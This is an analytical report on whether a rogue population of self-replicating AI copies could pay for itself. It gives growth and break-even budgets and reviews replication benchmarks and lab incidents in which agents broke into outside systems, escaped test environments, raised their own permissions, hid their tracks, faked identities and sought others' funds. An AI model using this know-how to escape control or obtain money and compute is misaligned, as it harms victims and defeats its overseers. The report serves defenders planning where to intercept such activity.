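The test was easy in ways that matter for judging compute as a source of income. The researchers built the targets, gave each a single simple flaw, left out the defences a real company would have, and told the agent where to find its target. Every target had a suitable GPU, but few servers reachable from the internet do. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable, which they did not test.

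Thieves may be able to get around this shortage with stolen cloud accounts, which let them start new servers in the victim's name. Google found that criminals who steal AI access also set up GPU hardware this way. Sysdig described an attack in which thieves launched more than 500 mining servers in 20 seconds. Those servers may not have been able to run a large model, and the bill for 500 new servers is easy to notice.

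*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running AI models inside cloud systems it had breached. This reduced outside monitoring of what the models were doing, which would also appeal to a rogue AI population. The human hackers chose their targets and broke in before they ran the models, so the case doesn't show whether an AI system could do those steps alone.

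A hijacked server is worth having only if the hijacker can keep using it for long enough. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder, far longer than the 30 to 60 minutes it took to make each copy. A single-GPU server of the kind they used rents for $1–2 an hour, so ten days on one would be worth $240–480. That is several hundred times what TeamTNT is known to have earned per machine. But GPUs are expensive, so their owners may notice sooner when someone else is using them.

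### What laboratories' own agents have broken into

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. A later METR investigation concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. On either account, they wanted a better result, not money or a new place to run.

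The break-in is still much stronger evidence of access than Air and colleagues' experiment, because Hugging Face is a real company with real defences. It suggests that the best agents can get into harder targets than the easy ones in the experiment. But the agents that broke in ran on leading commercial models and on servers that OpenAI paid for. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport argues that OpenAI was in effect running many hundreds of separate agents on the same servers. A rogue AI population would have to buy or steal the compute for an effort of that size.

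Besides the Hugging Face case, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major AI companies acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions or tried to cover their tracks. But in an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

None of these accounts describes an agent that made money from its access or left a copy running on somebody else's server after the developer stepped in. Most of the agents were trying to finish or cheat on a task, so they had little reason to try either. An agent that wanted to keep its access might behave very differently, and we can't judge from these incidents how well it would do.

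### How a population could use compute before losing it

The three kinds of stolen compute have different weaknesses:

| Measure | Paid AI services | Ordinary machines | GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first dollar | Low: one working key | Low: many poorly protected machines | Medium: suitable servers are scarce |
| Portability | None, except by reselling access at a discount | Very poor: mining loses most of the value | None, though a copy can move to another server |
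| Labour need | Low | Low once automated | Model hours to find, enter and set up each server |
| Exposure to interdiction | High: the provider can cancel a key at once | Medium: the drain is slow, but owners can remove the thief | Medium to high: use is costly and visible |
| Size and depletion of the pool | Growing, with no reliable yearly total | Very large, but worth little per machine | Small but growing |

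A population could deal with the lack of storage by moving constantly, much as a rebel group might raid one mine after another. It would have to use part of its compute to look for the next server, and it could lose many copies at once if a software update closed a flaw they all relied on.

Stolen compute may be more useful for cutting the cost of earning money in other ways. When GPT-5 searched new smart contracts for flaws, its simulated takings were $3,694 and its API fees were $3,476. With a stolen key, the thief would have kept all $3,694, enough to rent a server for about five months at a dollar an hour. The thief would still have that money after the owner cancelled the key and cut off access.

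## Where income can be stopped and when a population could grow

Money from scams, theft or clients usually arrives in a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet. Before the money can pay to run a copy of the AI, the population may have to exchange it for a currency that a cloud provider accepts, and the provider has to accept the customer. The server then has to stay on long enough for the copy to earn back what the server cost. The same few kinds of company control these steps however the population earns its money.

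### Where companies can stop the money

Banks have the clearest record of stopping income, because they can recall a transfer if the victim reports it quickly. Cryptocurrency payments don't go through a bank, and Marino and Juels explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that nobody can normally freeze a blockchain account or reverse a payment.

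Stablecoins, which are tokens whose price tracks a currency such as the dollar, are an exception because the company that issues them can block an address or confiscate its tokens. A population that owed rent in dollars would find it convenient to keep its savings in stablecoins despite this risk, because the price of Bitcoin might fall between a theft and the next bill.

It is much less clear how often issuers use this power in time. Marino and Juels give no total for frozen tokens, and they note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers. Recovery figures for cryptocurrency theft combine all methods. Victims got back 10.9% of the stolen value in the first half of 2026.

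Exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, often have to check who their customers are, as do many companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers. A check links an anonymous address to a name that investigators can request. But the rules differ between countries, and some exchanges apply them poorly. Charles Parks mined coins on stolen computing power and moved them through exchanges and banks, whose checks didn't stop him at the time.

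An agent can also lose money without defenders doing anything. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. Such losses reduce the surviving share just as a freeze does.

### Where companies can stop the compute

The cloud provider's check of its customer comes last, just before the money is spent on compute. It may be the most important check, because Qu and colleagues report that some sellers of servers and model access now take cryptocurrency, and a population that bought from them would never need an exchange. Demanding payment in advance would have stopped Parks, who left his bills unpaid, but a provider has less reason to suspect a customer who pays on time.

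A provider can switch off a server in seconds once it knows which one, but finding it takes longer. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reviewed the cases disclosed in the summer of 2026 in which agents attacked outsiders during tests. Detection took at least several days in every case, and sometimes weeks or months. The people running those tests were supposed to be watching, whereas a cloud provider knows little about what its customers do. But an agent that attacks a real company gives that company a reason to look for it.

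In a 2024 analysis of how rogue agents might spread, METR thought authorities would find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert hacking skills, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks defenders would almost certainly catch a spreading model early, because each new copy means moving about 100 gigabytes, which is very conspicuous on a company's network.

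O'Reilly's argument is strongest for hijacked servers. A provider that rents out GPUs expects customers to load large models, so it would need some other sign that a customer is an autonomous AI. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated orders for servers and requiring proof that a human is involved in sensitive transactions.

### How well agents get compute and keep it

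AISI has tested many of these steps separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the four abilities that AISI thinks self-replication requires, from obtaining the weights to keeping access to new machines. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, an agent has to install a copy of itself across a network, and the copy has to be able to do the same. In another, the agent has to follow a written specification to build a system that controls many machines. Where possible, AISI used simulated payment processors and cloud providers.

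Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the original study, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families and on the hardest versions of nine. The models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

These scores are generous, because a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on only 6.7% of single attempts would pass about half the time under that rule (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Retrying is easy in a simulation, but a real bank or cloud provider might block an applicant after the second attempt.

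Later models did much better. On the 11 of the 20 evaluations that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at getting money and compute, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they would have to complete every step in sequence undetected. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time.

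*SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, also found significant obstacles to copies persisting, including agents losing track of context and groups of agents making poor decisions.

AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results by 26 October 2026, so the best recent evidence comes from narrower tests. Air and colleagues measured a rise in the success rate from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models also improved, with GPT-5 never succeeding and GPT-5.4 succeeding in 33% of attempts. Installing a copy is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, at least on easy targets. But those copies only had to run for the length of an experiment, and nobody has published a comparable improvement in keeping a copy running for weeks.

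Agents have also begun to create fake identities without being told to. In AISI tests with live internet access, they used these identities to try to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The attempts failed, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. An invented person has no passport, so a fake identity would not get an agent through a serious identity check, but it might be enough for a weak one.

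### Paying the bills and outrunning shutdowns

Qu and colleagues set two conditions for an agent that nobody supports. The agent has to break even over some period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failures and retries

An agent that breaks even can pay for itself, but it is still easy to stop if it depends on one server or one account. Closing either disables it, however much money is in its wallet. Persistence therefore requires a second condition:

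rate of starting new copies > rate of takedowns

Some agents already hold their own money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, was given some of a joke currency and promoted it until its holding was worth more than $1 million. That would pay for a lot of compute, but Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents depend on joke currencies alone, and a change in one platform's rules could end that income.

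A population of AI copies that only breaks even can't afford to replace the copies it loses, so it shrinks with every takedown. It can grow only if its copies earn more than it costs to run them and replace the ones it loses.

### A budget for growth

A simple budget can show how large that surplus has to be. Suppose that each copy takes in g dollars a day and the population keeps a share s of that. A copy costs c dollars a day to run, a new copy costs K dollars to start, and defenders shut down a fraction m of all copies each day. If the population spends its whole surplus on new copies, then:

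daily growth rate = (s × g − c) / K − m

The population grows when (s × g − c) / K is greater than m. Rearranging this gives the takings at which it neither grows nor shrinks:

break-even takings = (c + m × K) / s

For a worked example, suppose that a copy needs eight GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, or $480 a day. Starting another costs $5,000, which is about ten days' rent and has to cover accounts, deposits and failed attempts. Half the takings survive, and defenders shut down 2% of copies a day, so the average copy lasts 50 days. Each copy then has to take in $1,160 a day:

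(480 + 0.02 × 5,000) / 0.5 = 1,160

This is a lot for one worker, but a server of that size can run many agents at once. If it ran 20, each would have to bring in $58 a day.

Above break-even, growth can be fast. At $2,000 a day, each copy would have a surplus of $520, and the population would grow by 8.4% a day and double in under nine days. If a sweep shut down 90% of the copies, the population would recover in about four weeks, unless the sweep also reduced what the copies could earn or made them more expensive to replace.

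Small populations are more fragile. A lone copy taking in $2,000 a day would need almost ten days to save for a second copy, with an 18% chance of being shut down first. At $1,200 a day, it would need about six weeks, and the chance would rise to 57%. This is similar to the economist Paul Collier's entry threshold, the size a rebel group has to reach before it can survive.

Growth ends when the copies compete for the same money. If the whole population shares a pool of M dollars a day, each new copy lowers the average until takings fall to break-even. The population then levels off at:

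number of copies = s × M / (c + m × K)

With the same assumptions, a pool of $1 million a day supports about 862 copies.

### What current prices change

The single-GPU servers that Air and colleagues used rent for $1–2 an hour, less than $2.50. Eight GPUs at $1.50 an hour would cost $288 a day and lower break-even takings to $776. But GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed Anthropic's replication test, needs at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its files. At $1.50 an hour, those would cost $468 a day, so $480 a day is still a reasonable estimate for a large open-weight model.

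A much smaller model changes the result. The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests fits on one GPU, which costs $36 a day at the same price. If restarting a copy cost ten days' rent, or $360, the copy would need to take in only $86 a day to break even. A pool of $1 million a day would then support about 11,600 copies. However, there is no good evidence that a model this small can earn $86 a day by itself, and a copy on one GPU can run fewer agents at once.

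Measured values are harder to find for the surviving share, s, and the takedown rate, m. The 10.9% recovery rate for stolen cryptocurrency would leave s close to 0.9, but launderers, helpers and the agents' own mistakes would lower it further by an unknown amount. No one can measure m directly without a known population of rogue copies. One guide is that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 7% a day.

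This table keeps the $480 daily cost and $5,000 start-up cost, and shows the break-even takings per copy and the number of copies that $1 million a day would support:

| Takedown rate | 90% of takings survive | 50% survive | 10% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a day | $644; 1,552 copies | $1,160; 862 copies | $5,800; 172 copies |
| 7% a day | $922; 1,084 copies | $1,660; 602 copies | $8,300; 120 copies |
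| 20% a day | $1,644; 608 copies | $2,960; 338 copies | $14,800; 68 copies |

If defenders halve the share of its takings that a copy keeps, the copy must take in twice as much to break even. Shutting down more copies has a smaller effect at first, because rent is the larger cost. Increasing the takedown rate from 2% to 7% a day raises break-even takings by only 43%. Replacing lost copies costs more than renting servers only if defenders shut down more than 9.6% of copies a day. For expensive copies that last for weeks, defenders would therefore gain more by stopping a large share of the money than by finding a few more servers.

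Identity checks also make each new copy more expensive to start. If stricter checks raised K from $5,000 to $20,000, break-even takings would rise from $1,160 to $1,760 at a takedown rate of 2%, and from $1,660 to $3,760 at 7%. Checks and shutdowns therefore strengthen each other, since after every shutdown the population has to get past the checks again to open another account.

### The four sources in one budget

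The four sources of income differ in how much money there is and in who can stop it. With the original assumptions, every $100 million of yearly takings supports about 236 copies. The table applies that rate to what people now take:

| Source | Yearly takings by people | Copies if one population took it all | Who can stop it | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | $11.7 billion in investment fraud and business email compromise reported to the FBI | About 27,600 | Banks, stablecoin issuers, exchanges, cloud providers | Attempts needed per victim |
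| Cryptocurrency theft | At most $470 million through flaws in smart contracts | About 1,100 | Rescuers, stablecoin issuers, exchanges, cloud providers | Cost of finding new flaws with current models |
| Paid work | $250–600 million by North Korea's remote workers | About 590–1,400 | Platforms, employers, banks, cloud providers | Whether an AI with no legal identity can get paid |
| Stolen compute | No reliable total | Depends on the supply of suitable servers | Server owners, cloud providers, AI companies | How many servers it could take, and for how long |

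No population would take all the money available. If it took 1% of the money from the two kinds of fraud, it could support about 276 copies. The figure for paid work covers only one group's earnings in a much larger market, so the figures for the three sources aren't quite comparable. Still, scams are the only source with a known pool large enough to support tens of thousands of expensive copies.

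The table also leaves out the cost of earning. When GPT-5 searched for flawed contracts, only 5.9% of its simulated takings remained after subtracting the cost of the search. If a population searched with its own copies, c would include this cost, but if it bought access to a better model, the fees would have to be subtracted from g.

Stolen compute is different because there is no rent to pay on a hijacked server. In tests by Air and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded on a third of its attempts. If every attempt took an hour, one copy could start eight more in a day. That is over a hundred times a takedown rate of 7%, so it would satisfy Qu and colleagues' second condition. But suitable servers are scarce outside the laboratory, so their supply would probably limit growth long before the speed of copying did.

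The budget also helps to interpret an old disagreement among METR's researchers over whether rogue agents with only the minimum abilities would grow beyond the equivalent of 10,000 H100 processors, which Longterm Wiki describes as a dangerous scale. That many processors would run 1,250 copies of the size in the worked example, and the copies would have to take in $1.45 million a day, or about $530 million a year. Exploiting flaws in smart contracts doesn't bring in that much, even if one thief takes it all. The amount is near the top of the range for North Korea's remote workers and about 4.5% of the takings from the two largest kinds of fraud. To reach this scale on rented servers, a population would have to become one of the world's larger criminal enterprises.

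### A simulated fleet that rented its own servers

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) came closest to testing the whole cycle, though without an AI model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* describes the network they built, in which servers share freely licensed videos and pay their own rent. Each server, or node, has a Bitcoin wallet and applies fixed rules every 12 hours. It extends its lease when less than 30 days remain. It starts a new node if it can pay for one and still keep 81 to 114 days of rent. If it has less than two days left, it sends its remaining money to the richest node it can identify and lets its lease expire.

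Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real software on a private copy of the Bitcoin network and a simulated server market. A simulated day took about 22 seconds. A node cost €98 for 30 days.

In one run, the first node received €10,000 and the fleet had no other income. The fleet grew to 33 nodes in the first 25 days and added none after that. Nodes began expiring on day 49, and the last expired on day 153. The same €10,000 would have kept a single node running for more than eight years. Copying protects a population against the loss of any one server, but without income it uses up savings much faster.

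In another run, simulated customers paid the nodes, and the fleet had roughly 40 to 80 nodes for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Payments were set at ten times the rent because the test network lost about half of them, so nodes received around five times what they needed. Dogariu and Pouwelse say this is well above a realistic income.

The growth budget gives a rough check on the result. A node that received five times its rent would have a surplus of about €13 a day. If a new node cost only its first month's rent, the fleet should have grown by about 13% a day. It actually grew from one node to about 70 in 60 days, or roughly 7% a day. Much of the difference probably comes from the reserves nodes keep and the money they give each new node.

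The rules also let each new node inherit a slightly different level of caution. While income was flowing, the less cautious nodes reproduced about 50% faster. The cautious ones were supposed to survive better when income stopped, but they died slightly more often. If AI copies behaved similarly, the ones that spent everything on new copies might dominate while income was flowing. The simulation is weak evidence about a long shortage, though, because it restored income whenever the fleet fell to 40 nodes.

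The simulation shows that software can handle the bookkeeping of renting, paying and copying without a person at each step. It doesn't test the harder parts of the budget. Total payments rose with the number of nodes, so the nodes never competed for a fixed pool of money, and no defender shut any of them down. The servers were far cheaper than those a capable AI would need. Running such an AI at $480 a day would cost $14,400 over 30 days, more than a hundred times as much as one of these nodes.

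People would still have had ways to stop the fleet. Every node installs updates from the same code repository, so whoever controls that repository controls the nodes. Dogariu and Pouwelse also warn that dying nodes concentrate money in the richest wallet, so losing that wallet would do more damage.

### The forecast of 100,000 rogue copies

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a 2025 scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, describes a much larger population. In early 2026 in this scenario, developers build the first AI that can replicate without human control. About six months later, someone openly releases a sufficiently capable model, and people send out copies with starting money and instructions to earn more. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue instances. About 70% of them focus on earning money, 20% on cyberwarfare, 7% on miscellaneous goals and 3% on destruction. The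 total reaches about one million in early 2027.

The scenario was fairly accurate about abilities, since Opus 4.6 and later the open-weight GLM-5.2 could install working models on easy targets in 2026. As far as anyone can tell, it was wrong about the population. On 9 October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents had already broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own test environments. He described a full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps near. Transformer noted that every incident reported by early August had happened during tests of hacking ability. A few copies could have gone unnoticed, but 100,000 of them committing fraud and competing for servers almost certainly could not have.

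The growth budget suggests one reason. If the 70,000 instances that focus on money each needed $1,160 a day, they would have to earn about $30 billion a year, over 40% more than all the losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025. If they were small models that needed $86 a day, the total would fall to $2.2 billion, which is large but possible for global crime. Many instances might also share one server. The forecast was therefore not absurd on cost alone, but it depended on either very cheap models that could earn money or a large supply of free compute.

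It also assumed that many people would deliberately release agents with money. Nothing in the budget prevents that. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to do it for profit and others as an experiment, so although it apparently hasn't happened yet, that could change quickly.

In the scenario, a cloud provider realises that a very capable AI is renting its servers, but reporting this would probably lead the authorities to confiscate the AI without compensation. Someone at the provider copies the model and sells access instead. The story is invented, but a rule that punishes providers for reporting would weaken the check that defenders may depend on most.

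Sceptics also argue that a rogue AI would have to bid for servers against companies, governments and ordinary criminals, many with better models and more money. A large open-weight model is expensive to run without a company's economies of scale, and the rogue AI's competitors can usually do whatever it can. By this argument, it wouldn't gain much as models get better and cheaper, because its competitors' models do too.

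This objection is strongest where the best competitor gets the money. A client can choose a lawful service over a rogue AI, and only the fastest thief can empty a flawed contract. The objection is weaker for scams, because victims don't choose the most capable scammer. The disadvantage may also be shrinking. AISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

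Qu and colleagues accept that costs will keep agents from supporting themselves in the near term, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow kind of work, or only some of the time. This is a good reply to the claim that no rogue AI could ever survive, but a weaker defence of forecasts of rapid growth, because the total income available from a narrow source is usually small. If a population found a niche worth $10 million a year, it could support about 24 copies under the original assumptions.

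## Rebel-finance findings that should carry over

Economists and political scientists drew their findings about rebels from wars in which people fought over territory. A rogue AI population doesn't have to feed fighters or hold ground, so these findings apply to it only if they don't depend on either. An analyst can check a finding by listing the steps from cause to effect and marking each one that needs human recruits, land or civilians. If the remaining steps still connect the cause to the effect, the finding should carry over. For example, the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein's finding that easy money attracts less committed recruits doesn't carry over, because an AI population grows by starting copies instead of recruiting people.

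An analyst can use a finding that passes the test to predict the direction of an effect, but not its size. The test can also miss weaknesses that AI systems have and rebels don't. Copies of one model may all share a flaw or rely on the same software, so a single discovery could expose all of them.

### Start-up money and minimum size

In Paul Collier's theory, rebels live by taking a cut of a country's exports of raw materials, which have to travel from mines and farms to a port. Soldiers guard these routes and will probably wipe out a small band that attacks one. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2000), express this as a condition for survival:

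rebel forces ≥ β × government forces

β is the smallest fraction of the government's strength at which rebels can attack and survive. If β were 5%, rebels facing 20,000 soldiers would need 1,000 fighters before they could safely start earning. Feeding them at a dollar a day would cost about $30,000 a month, and the group would not yet have an income. Collier, in *Rebellion as a quasi-criminal activity*, calls this minimum size an entry threshold and argues that it leaves rebels needing start-up finance. As a chain, with the marked links in brackets:

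the group is small → it attacks guarded mines or roads *(land)* → soldiers outnumber its fighters *(recruits)* → it loses before it can earn enough to grow

Collier and Hoeffler tested their wider theory on 161 countries between 1960 and 1999, and counted 73 cases of a country at peace falling into civil war. They concluded that the chance to control commodity exports was the main systematic cause. But they assumed the threshold and did not measure β. The political scientist James Fearon also found, in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, that the link between commodity exports and civil war is quite fragile even in Collier and Hoeffler's own data.

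Colombia's guerrillas show that a rebel group can survive for years while very small. According to Gutiérrez Sanín's *Criminal Rebels?* (2003), the FARC had only 400–600 members in 1978, 14 years after it began. The ELN had just over a hundred in the mid-1970s, after a crushing defeat in 1973. Collier and Hoeffler put most rebel groups at 500 to 5,000 members. The FARC and ELN probably lasted because they seldom met the army and spent much of their time walking long distances through the jungle.

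The theoretical model in *Rebel Tactics* fits this history. In it, conventional fighting works best with many fighters, but even a small group of extremists can use terrorism or guerrilla attacks effectively. Collier's threshold therefore seems to apply to groups that fight in the open. In a passage that Gutiérrez Sanín summarises, Collier makes a similar distinction between rebellion, which has to be large, and household theft, which depends on secrecy and stays small.

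An AI population that survived by hiding would not face Collier's threshold, because a scammer doesn't have to outnumber the police to take a payment. It would still be fragile while small, but its survival would depend on how quickly defenders find copies rather than on the number of defenders per copy.

Hiding may limit growth instead. The Colombian groups stayed marginal for more than a decade and grew only after the FARC moved into coca-growing regions and guerrillas increased kidnapping and bank raids. Gutiérrez Sanín also lists political discontent and lessons from a rival guerrilla group as possible causes, so money may not explain all of the growth. AI copies can spread across many providers and countries, which may make hiding limit growth less, but each extra copy adds victims, payments or network traffic that somebody might notice.

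The need for start-up money carries over, because an AI copy has to run before it can earn. Collier describes three ways for rebels to get it: ordinary crime, a foreign government, or contributions from members and supporters. A copy could similarly start on stolen compute, with money from a state, or with a wallet that somebody filled for it. It would need much less money than rebels do, since running a copy on one GPU costs about $36 a day, compared with $1,000 a day to feed the fighters in the example above.

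The government of Southern Rhodesia initially financed Renamo, a rebel group in Mozambique. That government collapsed soon afterwards, but Renamo kept itself going for many years. An AI agent with its own income might likewise keep running after its developer stopped paying for it.

The threshold could return if an AI population had to defend something in the open, such as a data centre. It could also return if defenders became able to clear out any small population in one sweep, because a population would then need more copies than one sweep could reach to survive.

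### Portable income and long survival

Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?*, identified five factors strongly related to how long civil wars last. Wars that grew out of coups or revolutions tended to be short, while those in which rebels got major funding from contraband, such as opium, diamonds or coca, tended to be long.

Later work separated two ways of living off the same resource. A group can extort money from whoever runs a mine or pipeline, or it can smuggle the goods out and sell them itself. Walsh, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Rebellion*, introduced a dataset that records which of these strategies rebel groups used and when. Using data of this kind, Conrad and colleagues (2019), in *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration*, found that wars lasted significantly longer only when rebels smuggled. They had predicted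 this because smuggling makes a group more flexible and mobile when the government attacks. The chain is roughly:

the group smuggles → it keeps its income when the army attacks → it can pay its fighters *(recruits)* → it retreats to places the army can't easily search *(land)* → it survives for longer

An AI population can replace both marked links. It has to pay for servers instead of fighters, and it would probably depend even more on a regular income. Loyalty or fear may keep unpaid fighters from leaving, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer as soon as a bill is overdue. As for land, *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict* presents evidence that geographic factors such as location affect how long wars last. Copies can hide among a provider's ordinary customers instead of in mountains, since the chain only requires a place that defenders find hard to search.

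This reading assumes that contraband prolongs wars by helping rebels survive. Fearon instead attributes the longer wars to the two sides' failure to reach a settlement. Graham makes the related argument that most governments can't let former rebels keep an income from drugs or kidnapping, so neither side expects a peace deal to hold. If failed bargaining explained the whole effect, the finding would apply to AI only if governments had a population they could bargain with. Conrad and colleagues' result is some evidence that survival matters too, since they expected smuggling to help because it makes rebels harder to defeat.

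Graham illustrates her argument with two Colombian groups, the ELN and the EPL. They had similar aims, numbers and recruits, and the army almost destroyed both in the 1970s. The ELN turned to extortion and kidnapping, while the EPL barely recovered and made peace in 1991. The ELN was still fighting when Graham wrote two decades later. The comparison supports the idea that income helps a group survive, but it covers only two groups, and much of the ELN's money came from extortion, which Conrad and colleagues did not find to prolong wars.

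Macartan Humphreys' 2005 article *Natural Resources, Conflict, and Conflict Resolution* found that wars in resource-rich countries tended to be shorter and more often ended in a military victory. This seems to contradict Fearon, but Humphreys measured what countries produced, whereas Fearon looked at how rebels paid for their wars. A government can also spend diamond money on weapons, so whichever side controls the mines may win quickly. A study described by GSDRC, a service that summarises development research, fits this explanation. It found no country-level effect of resources on the length of war, and attributed the effect it did find to the viability of rebel movements.

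Money from autonomous work should therefore help AIs persist without helping them win. To win a civil war, a group has to seize and govern territory, which takes people as well as money. A population of AI copies could last for years on scams without getting closer to running a country.

Conrad and colleagues' distinction also suggests that AI populations would last longest if their earnings were easy to move. Cryptocurrency from investment fraud or flawed contracts is like smuggled goods, because a population can take it to another provider or country. An account on a freelance platform is more like a pipeline that rebels extort, because someone else controls the only source of the money. Stolen access to a paid AI service is even less dependable, because the provider can cancel it at once.

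Some evidence goes against even this limited conclusion. *Fueling rebellion*, a study of maritime piracy, found that piracy by weaker rebel groups was associated with shorter wars, although piracy is a highly mobile source of income. Piracy may provoke more opposition than a weak group can survive. A small AI population that stole from a large exchange could have the same problem.

Ross noted that some rebels turned to contraband after their wars had begun, so long wars may lead to smuggling, and smuggling may also prolong wars. If a study followed groups before and after they began smuggling and found that it did not help them survive, there would be little reason to apply this finding to money earned by autonomous AI work.

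### Hidden takings and where to tax them

Eastern Congo has provided unusually good evidence on how wealth that is easy to hide affects the people who try to tax it. In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra used surveys of local people to reconstruct when armed groups had controlled their villages and mines. He then compared how the groups responded to increases in the price of coltan and in the price of gold.

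Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky, so miners can't easily hide how much they mine. When its price rose sharply in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, protected them and taxed the output. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their money and taxed people there, partly by charging them for permission to mine.

In this comparison, the miners correspond to the AI population, and the armed groups correspond to any government or criminal trying to take its money:

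earners can hide their takings → taxing the source brings in little → the taxer moves to where earners spend the money *(land, civilians)*

Miners spend money in the villages where they eat, drink and sleep. AI copies similarly have to spend money on compute. If defenders can't seize the copies' earnings at the source, they should therefore look to the companies that sell the copies servers. Sánchez de la Sierra's evidence is useful here because the armed groups were trying to get as much money as they could. They had strong reasons to tax gold at the mine and still moved to the villages.

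Some kinds of digital income are easier to hide than others. A bank transfer is like coltan, since the bank can see the amount and the account holder. Monero is harder to trace, which makes it closer to gold. Bitcoin and ether fall in between, because anyone can follow the coins but may not know who controls them. Investigators can therefore track stolen coins for weeks without being able to identify the thief until the thief uses a company that verifies its customers' identities.

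AI copies also have more choice than gold miners about where they spend their money. A miner can't easily buy food in another country, but a copy can rent a server there. If one provider asks for a passport, the copies can try another. The finding therefore supports checks by compute sellers in general, but gives little reason to expect much from a check by one company.

Much better tracing would weaken the case for concentrating on spending, because defenders could then identify and seize stolen funds soon after a theft. A large supply of hijacked servers would also weaken it, because a population that paid for nothing would make no payments for defenders to intercept.

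### What happens after one source closes

In 2010 the United States passed a law requiring companies to disclose whether their products contained certain minerals from Congo or its neighbours. Its supporters hoped to cut off money to armed groups. Many buyers stopped taking tin, tantalum and tungsten from the region altogether. Gold remained much easier to smuggle and sell than those three minerals.

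Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim tested the law's effects in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017). They used records of where violent incidents happened to compare mining areas before and after it. Looting of civilians increased, and battles between militias shifted towards gold-mining areas. They argue that a militia living off a tin mine has a reason to keep the local people safe and working, but that once the mine stops paying, the militia may rob them or leave to fight over gold.

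buyers boycott one mineral → militias lose income but keep their weapons and their costs → they loot nearby villages *(civilians)* or fight for gold mines *(land)*

Both responses depend on something AI populations lack, but the steps leading up to them do not. A population that loses one source of income still has the same model and the same server bills, so it has a reason to try another. It can also switch more easily than a militia, which has to march to a new mine and perhaps fight for it. A capable general model can go from writing scam messages to searching smart contracts within a day.

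An OpenAI research model has already done something similar on a small scale. After it failed to get free test currency, it went looking for somebody else's. A single incident can't show how often agents would do this with real money.

How much income a population could replace depends on which source closed. A population that could no longer steal through contract flaws could find far more money in scams. But those thefts could replace only about 4% of the reported takings from the two largest kinds of fraud, even if one population committed them all. Closing a small source is therefore likely to redirect a population, while closing the largest might shrink it.

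The increase in looting suggests that some AI populations might turn from freelance work to scams if platforms drove them out while scams remained easy. Platforms could probably do this sooner than police could stop investment fraud, because platforms control the accounts. The shift would harm more people, since paid work is the least harmful source of income. Checks on the purchase of compute carry less of this risk because they make money less useful, whatever its source.

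The Congolese result calls for caution because the law's effect is hard to separate from that of a mining ban, which the country's president imposed on the eastern provinces in September 2010 and lifted the following March. The comparison with AI could also fail if populations of agents specialize. An agent may need months to build up accounts, tools and a reputation for one kind of work. If that work were cut off and the agent ran out of money before it could replace them, it could no longer operate.

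### Protection in return for a share

A population under pressure might also look for a protector. Snyder explains how rulers and private earners come to share lootable wealth by ranking how each side views four arrangements, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst:

| Who controls the income | Rulers' ranking | Private earners' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers alone | 1 | 4 |
| Rulers and private earners together | 2 | 2 |
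| Nobody, because rulers block the trade | 3 | 3 |
| Private earners alone | 4 | 1 |

Rulers can often block a lootable trade even though they can't monopolise it. If their threat to block it is credible, they and the people running the trade both do better by sharing the revenue. Rulers can also offer protection from rivals, or legal status for money made from crime.

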